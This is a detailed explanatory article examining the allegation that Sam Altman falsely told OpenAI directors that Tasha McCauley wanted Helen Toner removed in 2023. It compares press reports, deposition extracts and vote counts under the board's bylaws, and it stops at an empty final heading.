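# The allegation that Sam Altman misrepresented OpenAI directors' views to one another

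## The board, the directors and the paper that started the dispute

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, tried to remove Helen Toner from its board. According to people familiar with the board's thinking, he misrepresented directors' views to one another in the process, and told some of them that another director, Tasha McCauley, also wanted Toner removed, which McCauley disputed. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg report that relied on those unnamed people, also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

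At most companies, the alleged statement about McCauley would count as ordinary office politics, but OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable mission rather than to shareholders. They had the power to dismiss the chief executive and did so on 17 November 2023.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity. They planned to rely on private donations, but within a few years they realised that the computing power they needed would cost far more than individuals would give. After Musk left in 2018, the others created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's directors, and it went on to raise billions of dollars from investors. The directors owed their fiduciary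 duty, the legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to the company's website, which Metz, Mickle and Isaac quote in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (*The New York Times*, 2023).

OpenAI's investors had no vote on its board. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023 but still had no seat, according to OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). The directors served without pay. They dismissed Altman without advance notice, and the news horrified investors and many of the staff.

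### The six directors

The nonprofit board had six members in autumn 2023, three of whom worked at the company. Altman ran the company, and Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board. Sutskever, a computer scientist who had come from Google Brain, was chief scientist. Since July he had also led a new team assigned to keep future "super intelligent" systems under control.

The other three were the independent directors, who had no job at OpenAI and, according to the company, held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had earlier been chief executive of GeoSim Systems, according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She had been on OpenAI's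 board since 2021, according to Fortune (2024).

The board shrank in 2023 when three directors left: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft board member; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. Those who stayed could not agree on replacements, and they were already deadlocked when the dispute about Toner's seat began. Two people familiar with the deliberations told Metz and colleagues that the directors vetted four candidates for a single seat but could not agree on any of them, and that the stalemate deepened a divide between Altman and Brockman and the other members. The same reporters write that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year before the firing.

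### What Toner's paper says

In October 2023, CSET published Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for policymakers, most of which has nothing to do with OpenAI. It examines how a government or a company can make others believe its declared intentions about AI when such declarations are easy to make and a misreading could lead to a dangerous escalation. It draws on the idea of a costly signal, which is a statement or action that will harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if the sender does not follow through.

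"Decoding Intentions" sorts costly signals into four types. A sender can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It can incur sunk costs at the outset, for instance by building test facilities. It can take on installment costs, which fall due later, by agreeing to sustained verification. It can also bear reducible costs, such as investment in more interpretable AI models, which it incurs up front but may recover over time depending on what it does next.

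Three case studies follow. The first is about military AI, and the second is about governments' promises to build human rights and privacy into AI. The third, which led to Altman's complaint, is about companies that release large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

That case study compared two companies. OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card", a document on the model's risks and testing. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers interested in those risks received the card well, but that it seemed to have been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They attributed this to the company's other actions, above all the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. In partial defence of OpenAI, they noted that it had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview" and that its customers were already widely using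 the underlying model, GPT-3.5. This was presumably why OpenAI saw no need for safety testing as detailed as GPT-4's.

Toner and her co-authors were more critical of the consequences. Competitors, afraid of falling behind, tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews; Google created a fast-track "green lane" for releasing products. To them, this looked "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also listed other criticisms that OpenAI had drawn over copyright, the labour conditions of the people who annotate training data, and "jailbreaks", tricks that let users bypass a chatbot's safety limits.

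The paper contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a product of similar capability. By giving up possible revenue, Anthropic had accepted what the paper called an installment cost, which made its statements about safety more credible. The paper interpreted the delay as a way to promote industry norms and avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

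The passage compares how credible OpenAI's and Anthropic's signals would look to an outsider. It does not claim that OpenAI's models were unsafe, or that Anthropic's were safer. But OpenAI plainly comes off worse, "corner-cutting" is not a neutral word, and one of the three people who wrote the paper was an OpenAI director.

### Altman's objection and Toner's defence

A few weeks before the firing, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper. Metz and colleagues report that *The New York Times* has viewed an e-mail he then sent to colleagues. In it he complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He said that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI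 over the data it had used to build its systems. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight" and that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

This e-mail is the strongest evidence about the dispute over the paper, because Altman wrote it at the time and reporters read it themselves. According to a single unnamed source in The Star's report, Altman feared that if a director said anything critical in public, regulators might conclude that OpenAI had deeper problems. That account fits the e-mail, and the worry had some basis, since an agency looking into a company will probably give more weight to a remark by one of its directors than to the same remark by an unconnected academic.

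The comparison with Anthropic may also have stung because of how its founders reportedly left OpenAI. Three people told Metz and colleagues that the founders had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and left after they failed. Anthropic denies this, and told the newspaper that there was "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" when its founders left.

Toner defended the paper as academic work that, she said, analysed how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of the countries and companies developing AI. Altman disagreed, though the e-mail suggests they were partly arguing about different things. He objected to the criticism coming from a director and to the harm it might do to the company, while she was explaining what kind of text it was. Neither point refutes the other, because a fair piece of scholarship can still cause trouble for a company when one of its directors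 is an author. The board's unusual legal position made the disagreement worse, because a director whose duty is to humanity has less reason than most to keep quiet for the company's sake.

According to one person in The Star's account, Toner responded to Altman's concerns by emailing the rest of the board about the paper and offering to answer questions. Altman also spoke to some of the directors himself, and the McCauley claim comes from those conversations. A person involved told Metz and colleagues that senior leaders at the company, including Sutskever, discussed whether Toner should leave the board. A few weeks later, Sutskever voted with other directors to remove Altman.

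Toner has since played down the paper's importance. Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, quotes her from a May 2024 podcast interview in which she called it "way overplayed in the press". She said the problem was that Altman began lying to other directors after the paper came out in order to push her off the board. This is her allegation, and she has the most direct stake in the dispute after Altman. Other accounts give some support to her narrower point that the paper does not explain the firing by itself. One person told Bloomberg that directors had begun discussing whether to remove Altman "earlier in the fall". That phrase is too vague to show that the talks began before the quarrel over the paper, but people who described the board's thinking spoke of months of concern about Altman that went well beyond a single argument in October.

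### From publication to the new board

- **October 2023.** CSET published the paper, Altman objected, and he tried to have Toner removed. In the same month Sutskever lost some of his responsibilities, which The Star reports as a reflection of friction with Altman and Brockman. He later took his concerns to other directors and won over several, Toner among them. That autumn he also sent the three independent directors a 52-page document on Altman's conduct, the Sutskever memo.

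- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman. Sutskever read him a statement over a video call. In its public announcement OpenAI (2023) said that the board had carried out a "deliberative review process" and had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". This is the candor charge. The announcement described the effect on the board as "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", and gave no example of what Altman had said or withheld. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also took the chairmanship from Brockman, whom they had not invited to the meeting, but asked him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours: "Based on today's news, I quit", he wrote to employees in a note that Fortune (2023) reproduces.

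- **Later that day.** Executives confronted the remaining directors on a video call. Three people on the call told Metz and colleagues that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the board of endangering the company and so violating its responsibilities. Toner answered that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

- **Sunday 19 and Monday 20 November.** Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Microsoft had offered him and Brockman an AI laboratory of their own, and the staff could have followed them there. The letter also demanded the independent directors' resignations. Sutskever signed it, and at 5:15 on Monday morning he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

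- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the day, less than five days after the firing, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. He did not get his board seat back at that point. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board and Sutskever lost his place on it. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, came in. D'Angelo was the only director to stay. One person told Bloomberg's reporters that the outgoing directors had pushed to keep him, in part because they wanted somebody at OpenAI who would remember what had happened.

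## What Altman is said to have told other directors, and how McCauley's denial emerged

Altman talked to other directors about Toner in private, partly by telephone, in the weeks after her paper came out. What he told them is known from other people's recollections, which reporters published in 2023 without naming their sources. Toner has since given her account in an interview, and McCauley has given hers under oath. The accounts agree on the order of events but differ on how many directors heard the claim about McCauley and how strongly Altman put it.

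### An apology, then a round of calls

The fullest early account of these events is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a December 2023 *New York Times* article that drew on interviews with more than 25 people. In its account, Altman first told Toner by phone that her paper "could cause problems". Toner offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted. He then sent executives the e-mail saying he had reprimanded her.

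*The Wall Street Journal* reported soon after the firing that Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better in the paper. She said she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider readership. Some executives told her that everything to do with OpenAI ends up in the press. Charles Duhigg wrote in *The New Yorker* that she apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might take the paper.

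Toner could reasonably have thought that this settled the matter, but judging by his e-mail, Altman did not. Based on the published accounts, he may have accepted the apology in good faith and later decided it was not enough, or he may already have wanted her gone.

He then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to the *Times*'s unnamed sources with knowledge of the conversations. Duhigg's account, as summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, also says that Altman approached the directors one at a time about replacing Toner.

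Altman spoke to the directors one at a time, so anyone who heard him describe McCauley's opinion would have had to ask her whether he was right. One of them, Sutskever, testified in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had not dealt often with either Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he and Toner first discussed Altman's management. A mistaken or invented report of McCauley's view could therefore have gone unchecked for some time.

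### The directors compare notes

A person familiar with the board's discussions told Duhigg that when the directors eventually compared notes, some felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal. The same person said Altman would "play them off against each other" by lying about what other people thought, and that things like this had gone on for years.

Directors then asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner removed, and she answered that this was "absolutely false", according to the *Times* article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The article does not name the directors who asked or give a date, but *Time* magazine's 2023 profile of Altman as chief executive of the year placed the quarrel over the paper in late October. Altman lost his job on 17 November, so the calls, the comparison of notes and McCauley's denial probably all happened within about three weeks.

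McCauley would hardly have said "absolutely false" if she had told Altman that she was unhappy with the paper and could live with Toner's departure. In December 2023, though, readers had the phrase only from unnamed people describing what she had told her colleagues.

OpenAI's spokesperson told both the *Times* and Bloomberg that Altman remembered the conversations differently. That reply disputes the account of what he said on the calls, but implies that he made them.

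### From unnamed sources to named ones

In December 2023, Toner gave *The Wall Street Journal* an interview that Fortune (2023) describes as her side of the five-day crisis. She accused OpenAI of an "intimidation tactic" meant to make her restore Altman. The *Journal*'s description of the campaign against her, however, came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*, a news story about the interview, relays their claims that Altman confronted Toner and then "went behind her back" to the rest of the board, and that some directors concluded he had tried to mislead one of them into thinking another backed her removal.

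*Time* published a nearly identical account. Two people familiar with the discussions told the magazine that Altman had said to one director that another believed Toner "ought to be removed immediately", and that this was untrue. Neither version names McCauley, but the details match, as both describe Altman falsely telling one director that a colleague wanted Toner removed.

Toner made the accusation under her own name in a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman "started lying to other board members" to get rid of her. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the passage at length. Toner called this "another example" of conduct that had damaged the directors' ability to trust him, and said they were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for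 comment.

With those remarks, Toner made the charge under her own name, but she added little detail. In the quoted passages she does not mention McCauley or name the directors she says Altman lied to. She was the subject of his conversations and not a party to them, so her account of what he said is second-hand, based on what her colleagues told her. As she noted, the directors who compared notes were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. That gave them a reason to check what he told them, but it may also have made them more likely than a more trusting board to interpret a misunderstanding as a lie.

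The person Altman allegedly misled was named in March 2025, when the *Journal* published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, its reporter Keach Hagey's book about Altman. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the excerpt is based on dozens of interviews with insiders. According to the blogger thezvi's paraphrase in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the article, but McCauley had not said this. He says Hagey called this the most egregious of Altman's lies. Thezvi had argued since late 2023 that Altman's conduct merited dismissal, so his summary is best read as a partisan's report of a journalist's work. It is still the most specific version of the McCauley claim, since it identifies the speaker, the listener and the absent colleague, and gives a reason.

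### McCauley's answer under oath

Thousands of pages of evidence from *Musk v. Altman* became public in January 2026, including parts of depositions that McCauley and Toner had given in 2025. Heath (2026) published extracts in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. In one, a lawyer asks McCauley whether each of six incidents was among those that led the board to fire Altman. The fifth is "Mr. Altman's misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and McCauley answers "Yes."

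McCauley accepted under oath that Altman had misrepresented her. Her answer is the strongest evidence that the claim about her was false, because only she and Altman know at first hand what she had told him about Toner.

The exchange is still limited as evidence. The lawyer supplied the whole description, including the words "misrepresentation" and "obviously", and framed the question around the reasons for the firing. The question did not cover what McCauley had said to Altman, who had told her of his claim, or when. She answered it with one word. She gave more detail on the next question, about a statement Altman allegedly made regarding the legal department and the GPT-4 Turbo model, replying that the directors had seen screenshots "to that effect".

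The phrase "should obviously leave" may also come from earlier journalism. Five of the lawyer's six incidents appear in thezvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt, and Musk's lawyers later showed Sutskever the excerpt as an exhibit. If the lawyer who questioned McCauley was also working from the excerpt, the phrase is not an independent record of what Altman said. McCauley's agreement would still be evidence, because she could have corrected a description of her own words.

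McCauley knows firsthand whether she said that Toner should leave the board. But she was not on the call when Altman allegedly told someone that she had, so she relied on her colleagues for that part of the claim.

### What Toner's testimony covers

The extracts from Toner's deposition that Heath published cover other disputes with Altman: the deadlock over new directors, an attempt in April 2023 to move D'Angelo off the board, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and his proposed campaign donation to Will Hurd. The McCauley claim does not come up in them.

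The published reports of the trial don't mention a false statement of McCauley's views either. Jurors watched a video of Toner's deposition on 6 May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who posted live updates for *The Verge* while it played, quote her as saying that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with "honesty and candor", led to the firing, rather than any one action. A later article in *The Verge* (2026) says that Toner also spoke of Altman's "manipulation" of board processes. She could have meant the calls about her own seat or, just as plausibly, the April dispute over D'Angelo's seat.

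Jurors heard testimony from McCauley, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* summarizes the former directors' testimony as a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", but it also doesn't describe the episode itself. The only published sworn evidence from the two women on the McCauley claim is therefore McCauley's "Yes".

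### Sutskever had supported Toner's removal

Sutskever's deposition, taken in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, suggests that the move against Toner was not Altman's alone. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him about Toner's October 2023 paper. He remembered that it praised Anthropic but could not remember what it criticised. He had found the article strange, and "a strange thing for her to do". When Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for an OpenAI director, he replied, "I thought it was not far from obviously inappropriate".

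She then asked whether he had talked to anyone about Toner being asked to leave. He had, "at least, with Sam", but could not remember the specifics. When Eddy asked whether he had supported removing Toner or asking her to go, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

This is sworn, first-hand testimony from Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman a few weeks after the events he described. It is consistent with a 2023 report in *The New York Times* that senior leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether Toner should leave. Sutskever was answering questions from OpenAI's own lawyer, and he had reasons to be on good terms with the company. He testified that he still had a financial interest in it and that it was probably paying his legal fees. But he did not simply repeat the company's case, since he also testified that he had thought Altman's dismissal appropriate and had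 considered it for at least a year.

Other people at OpenAI were uneasy about Toner's associations as well as her paper. She had once worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders were using a Slack channel that included Sutskever to discuss their fear that the press would portray them as effective altruists. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence". The quoted words do not mention Toner, but the *Journal* reported that some of the fears centred on her.

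If Altman told a director that he was not the only one who wanted Toner gone, he was telling the truth, at least while Sutskever supported removing her. Someone could have thought her paper a serious lapse without Altman's prompting. Sutskever's testimony contradicts the claim that Altman invented all the opposition to Toner.

It leaves open what Altman said about McCauley. Sutskever's opinion of the paper is not evidence of McCauley's, and even with one real supporter on the board, Altman might still have claimed a second. In the exchange about Toner's removal, Eddy did not ask Sutskever whether Altman had told him anything about McCauley.

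Sutskever also did not say when he expressed his support, or to whom, which leaves his reasons for it unclear. If Hagey is right that he was the director who heard the McCauley claim, he may have backed Toner's removal partly because he believed that McCauley, an independent director, already wanted it. He may equally have reached that view on his own as soon as he read the paper. Or he may have gone along with Altman in conversation while secretly talking to the independent directors. This last possibility fits his testimony that he kept his memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of those discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". But two years later Sutskever still described the paper as close to obviously inappropriate, which suggests that his objection was sincere.

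### The accounts side by side

| Account | Date | Who heard it from Altman | What he is said to have claimed | Who denied it | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, reprinted by The Star | 2023 | Some directors | McCauley also wanted Toner removed | McCauley, as others reported | Unnamed |
| *The New York Times*, reprinted by Honolulu Star-Advertiser | December 2023 | "Other board members" | McCauley wanted Toner removed | McCauley, as others reported: "absolutely false" | Unnamed |
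| Duhigg in *The New Yorker*, summarised by The Decoder | December 2023 | Several directors, one at a time | Fellow directors, not named, supported the removal | Some directors, after comparing notes | Unnamed |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, relayed in *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama* | December 2023 | One director | Another director backed the removal | Some directors, by inference | Unnamed |
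| *Time* | 2023 | One director | Another director thought Toner "ought to be removed immediately" | The magazine's two sources | Unnamed |
| Toner on *The TED AI Show*, quoted by Hetzner | May 2024 | "Other board members" | No words given; she calls it "lying" | Toner | Named, not sworn |
| Hagey's excerpt, paraphrased by thezvi | March 2025 | Sutskever | McCauley had said Toner should leave over the paper | Hagey, who writes that McCauley had said no such thing | Interviews with insiders |
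| McCauley's deposition, in Heath | 2025, public from January 2026 | Nobody named | McCauley had said Toner "should obviously leave the board" (the lawyer's words) | McCauley | Sworn |
| Sutskever's deposition | October 2025 | Sutskever discussed Toner's removal with Altman | He does not remember the specifics | Nobody; the question did not arise | Sworn |
| Toner's deposition, in Heath and Robertson and colleagues | 2025, played in court May 2026 | Not covered in the published extracts | Not covered | Not covered | Sworn |

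### One listener or several

The *Times* writes that Altman made a claim about McCauley's opinion to "other board members". The board had six members. Excluding Altman, McCauley and Toner, whom Altman wanted to remove, leaves Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever. Brockman was Altman's closest ally on the board, and no account describes him as feeling misled. The directors who took the matter to McCauley were therefore probably Sutskever, D'Angelo or both.

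Accounts that mention several directors and those that mention only one may also describe different things. Altman could have discussed Toner's future with all three men but brought up McCauley with only one. If a source said that he lobbied several directors and that he misrepresented McCauley, a reporter could easily have written that he misrepresented her to several directors. Toner's phrase about lying to "other board members" has the same ambiguity.

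Duhigg's version is harder to reconcile with the others because his source said that some directors felt Altman had misrepresented their own views, which would mean McCauley was not the only one. No other account identifies a second director whose views he misrepresented. Either Duhigg's source knew of another instance or the wording was imprecise.

### A quotation or an impression

Nobody has published Altman's exact words. In the two earliest versions that name McCauley, he describes what she wants, while in Hagey's version and the lawyer's question, he reports something she has said. This difference affects how damaging the allegation is.

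Someone can honestly misread what a colleague wants. Suppose McCauley had told Altman that the paper was a mistake and that Toner should have warned the board about it. He might have concluded that McCauley would not object to Toner's leaving, and then told the next director so more confidently than he should have. That would be careless, and convenient for him, but not necessarily a lie. It is much harder to misremember a colleague as having said that someone should "obviously" leave, or leave "immediately", if she said nothing of the kind.

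None of the versions describes a conversation between Altman and McCauley that could have given rise to the claim. If the two never discussed Toner's seat, there is almost no room for the innocent explanation. If they did, that explanation depends on what McCauley said. Her sworn answer establishes that, in her view, Altman misrepresented her, but it doesn't show how far his account differed from her actual words.

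The stronger wording was probably in circulation from the start, and some reporters toned it down. *Time* already had "immediately" in 2023, from two people, so the dates do not suggest that the story grew from "wanted" to "obviously" as it was retold.

### Facts with more than one source

The seven accounts of the calls should not be counted as independent evidence, because they may share sources. The unnamed people in the 2023 articles could include the four directors who fired Altman, or friends and advisers those directors had spoken to, and the same few people may have talked to several newspapers. Agreement between Bloomberg and the *Times* is therefore weaker corroboration than it seems, and accounts from people whose interests differed are more useful.

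The best-supported fact is that Altman tried to get Toner off the board and raised it with other directors. The directors' side alleged this, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that he and Altman had discussed removing her. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told Duhigg that Altman acknowledged having been "ham-fisted" in the attempt but denied any intent to manipulate the board.

McCauley's denial is nearly as well supported. Unnamed people reported it in 2023, and her deposition now supports their account. They may have learned of it from her, so the deposition isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that she held the same position in 2025 as she had in 2023, before the lawsuit.

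The claim that Altman made the statement is less well supported. Every detailed account from the directors' side includes it, and McCauley accepted it in her deposition, but she and Toner must have heard of it from someone else. No named person has said in a published account that Altman told them this directly. OpenAI disputed the directors' account on his behalf.

Only Hagey identifies Sutskever as the listener, which is plausible because he has testified that he and Altman discussed Toner's removal. He also testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for her article and did not know who had, so she must have learned of the conversation from another person or a document.

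## Why a false report of one director's view could matter on a board of six

If Altman told a colleague that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, he was in effect reporting how McCauley would vote. On a board of six, one vote could decide whether Toner kept her seat.

### The rule for removing a director

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the nonprofit's original bylaws, which took effect in January 2016. Under these bylaws, the directors are also the nonprofit's members, and only the members can elect or remove a director. They can do so at any time "with or without cause", so Altman would not have had to prove that Toner's paper had harmed the company. Each director has one vote, and no clause bars directors from voting on their own removal.

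The bylaws in force in 2023 do not appear to be public. They had probably changed by then, because the 2016 version allowed at most seven directors and the board had eight by 2019, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. We can therefore only assume that removing a director in 2023 took a majority of those in office, or four votes out of six.

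The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reported that the board decided by majority, so four people could make sweeping changes. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). His finding is about dismissing the chief executive, not directors, but four directors did remove both Altman and Brockman from the board in November 2023.

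Three votes could have been enough if at least one director missed the meeting. Under the 2016 text, four of the six directors made a quorum, and a majority of those present could act. But every director had to receive at least 48 hours' notice and could attend by telephone, so Toner and McCauley would have had time to arrange to attend. With all six present, a majority would have required four votes.

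### Counting to four

Altman wanted Toner off the board. Brockman, his closest ally there, has not said publicly how he would have voted, but it is reasonable to assume he would have supported removing her. Sutskever, who at one point supported her removal, would have been the third vote, and McCauley would have been the fourth, giving Altman a majority of the six directors.

| Director | Apparent position, if McCauley wanted Toner out | True position, given McCauley's denial |
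|---|---|---|
| Altman | For removal | For removal |
| Brockman | For removal (assumed) | For removal (assumed) |
| Sutskever | For removal | For removal, at least at one point |
| McCauley | For removal | Not for removal |
| D'Angelo | Unknown | Unknown |
| Toner | Against (assumed) | Against (assumed) |
| **Votes for removal** | **4 of 6: Toner loses her seat** | **3 of 6: Toner stays unless D'Angelo votes against her** |

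A false report of McCauley's view could have worked only by changing what someone else did, because Altman could not have used a vote she never cast. At a meeting, she would have voted no or abstained. The 2016 bylaws also let members act without a meeting by signing a written consent, but that required as many signatures as the votes needed at a full meeting, and hers would have been missing.

The effect of a false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board would have depended on who heard it. If Hagey is right that Altman said it to Sutskever, Sutskever would have counted Altman, Brockman and McCauley as three votes to remove Toner and his own as the decisive fourth. If D'Angelo had believed the same report and known Sutskever's position, he would have counted four votes without his own and might have seen no point in defending Toner. Had he gone along with the others, Altman would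 have had four real votes, whatever McCauley actually thought. None of this happened, and no published account shows that Altman planned it.

The same false report would usually have mattered less on a larger board. Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote in a post quoted by the BBC that most companies of OpenAI's size have between 8 and 15 directors. With 15 directors, Altman would have needed eight votes for a majority.

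### Resigning without a vote

Altman might not have needed a vote to get a director off the board. Under the 2016 bylaws, a director could resign at any time by written or electronic notice, and the resignation took effect on delivery, whether or not the board accepted it.

If somebody had told Toner that most of her colleagues, including McCauley, thought she should go, she could have resigned quietly or insisted on a vote she expected to lose in front of people she had to work with. She had already offered to write an apology for her paper, so she might well have chosen to resign. There would then have been no vote, and McCauley might never have learned that Altman had cited her.

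No account describes anyone saying this to Toner, and she did not resign until the settlement that brought Altman back. But it is the easiest way to remove a director, and the one where a false report is most likely to go undetected.

### What Toner's departure would have changed

Before Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left in 2023, the board had nine members, so a majority was five. The four directors who dismissed Altman that November would have been one vote short on that board.

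In his deposition, Sutskever agreed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would make it possible to replace Altman. He rejected the word "planning" because replacing Altman had not seemed feasible until then. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said that moment came after "a sequence of rapid departures" for different reasons.

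He did not say which of the departing directors he had considered friendly. Hoffman is the most likely. In an October 2022 exchange that Heath reproduces, Altman called him "generally a good board member" who had supported OpenAI when no one else would, even though Hoffman had just co-founded a competitor, Inflection. Sutskever wrote that he felt "betrayed" by it. According to Toner's deposition, Altman also wanted Hurd back and proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to his campaign while still expecting him to return to the board. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner objected, and Altman did not make the donation. It is harder to tell whether he considered Zilis friendly. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that she had raised a concern about Altman over the launch of ChatGPT, but also a warm message that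 she sent him after the firing.

The departures left six directors who could not agree on a seventh. Toner testified that they discussed adding an AI safety expert, and that Altman was dragging his feet and "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked". According to Heath, the board was considering four researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". McCauley testified that Altman had also proposed Bret Taylor, who joined the board after the firing, and that D'Angelo had interviewed him. She recalled that Taylor may himself have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern.

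A single vacancy caused so much trouble partly because six directors could split evenly. As long as Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, each side had three votes, enough to block any candidate but not to elect one. A seventh director who reliably sided with either group would have given it four of the seven votes, and therefore control of the board.

Removing Toner would have broken the stalemate from the other direction:

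| Board | Majority | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | Altman and Brockman alone | Independent directors and Sutskever | Independent directors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with Toner | 4 | 3, not enough | 2, not enough | 4, enough | 3, not enough |
| Five, without Toner | 3 | 3, enough | 2, not enough | 3, enough | 2, not enough |

Toner's removal would not by itself have saved Altman's job, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had a majority of three out of five. It would have mattered more if Altman had Sutskever's support. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could then have elected a new director, whereas on a board of six they could only block one. If the new director had been loyal to Altman, he would have had three of six votes, enough to prevent his dismissal even if Sutskever later turned against him.

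The pseudonymous writer Gwern made much the same argument within days of the firing, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted. Gwern wrote that expelling Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority" with which to appoint one director and then others, and called her paper a pretext. The vote count supports the claim about a majority, provided that Sutskever voted with Altman. Calling the paper a pretext is a guess about Altman's motive. In his own e-mail, Altman gave another reason for wanting her gone, the damage he thought a critical director could do during the FTC investigation. He could have meant this sincerely while also knowing how the votes stood. The independent directors could also see how the votes stood, so they had a reason to keep Toner whatever they thought of her paper.

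### Private calls and a group e-mail

Altman sounded out directors one at a time, as chief executives and board chairs often do before a contested vote, partly to find out whether it is worth holding and partly to spare a colleague embarrassment. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws even allowed members to sign separate copies of a written consent, which somebody would have had to collect from each of them. The independent directors' complaint is about the accuracy of what Altman relayed on those calls.

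But an inaccurate report is hard to catch in a private call, because the colleague whose view is being reported is not there to correct it. If Altman had raised Toner's seat at a meeting or in an email to all the directors, he would have had to describe McCauley's opinion in front of McCauley.

In April 2023, according to Toner's deposition in Heath, Altman e-mailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. His company, Quora, had a product called Poe, which used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner replied that the board had already decided a conflict was excessive if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora was not training any. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication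 difficulties inside OpenAI. Other directors asked questions, and Toner eventually persuaded Altman by phone to talk to D'Angelo about the problem first. D'Angelo kept his seat.

This is Toner's account, and she thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active. Even so, it shows the advantage of a shared e-mail, because Altman gave his reason to the group and Toner could compare it with what they had all agreed.

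### The four directors' own secrecy

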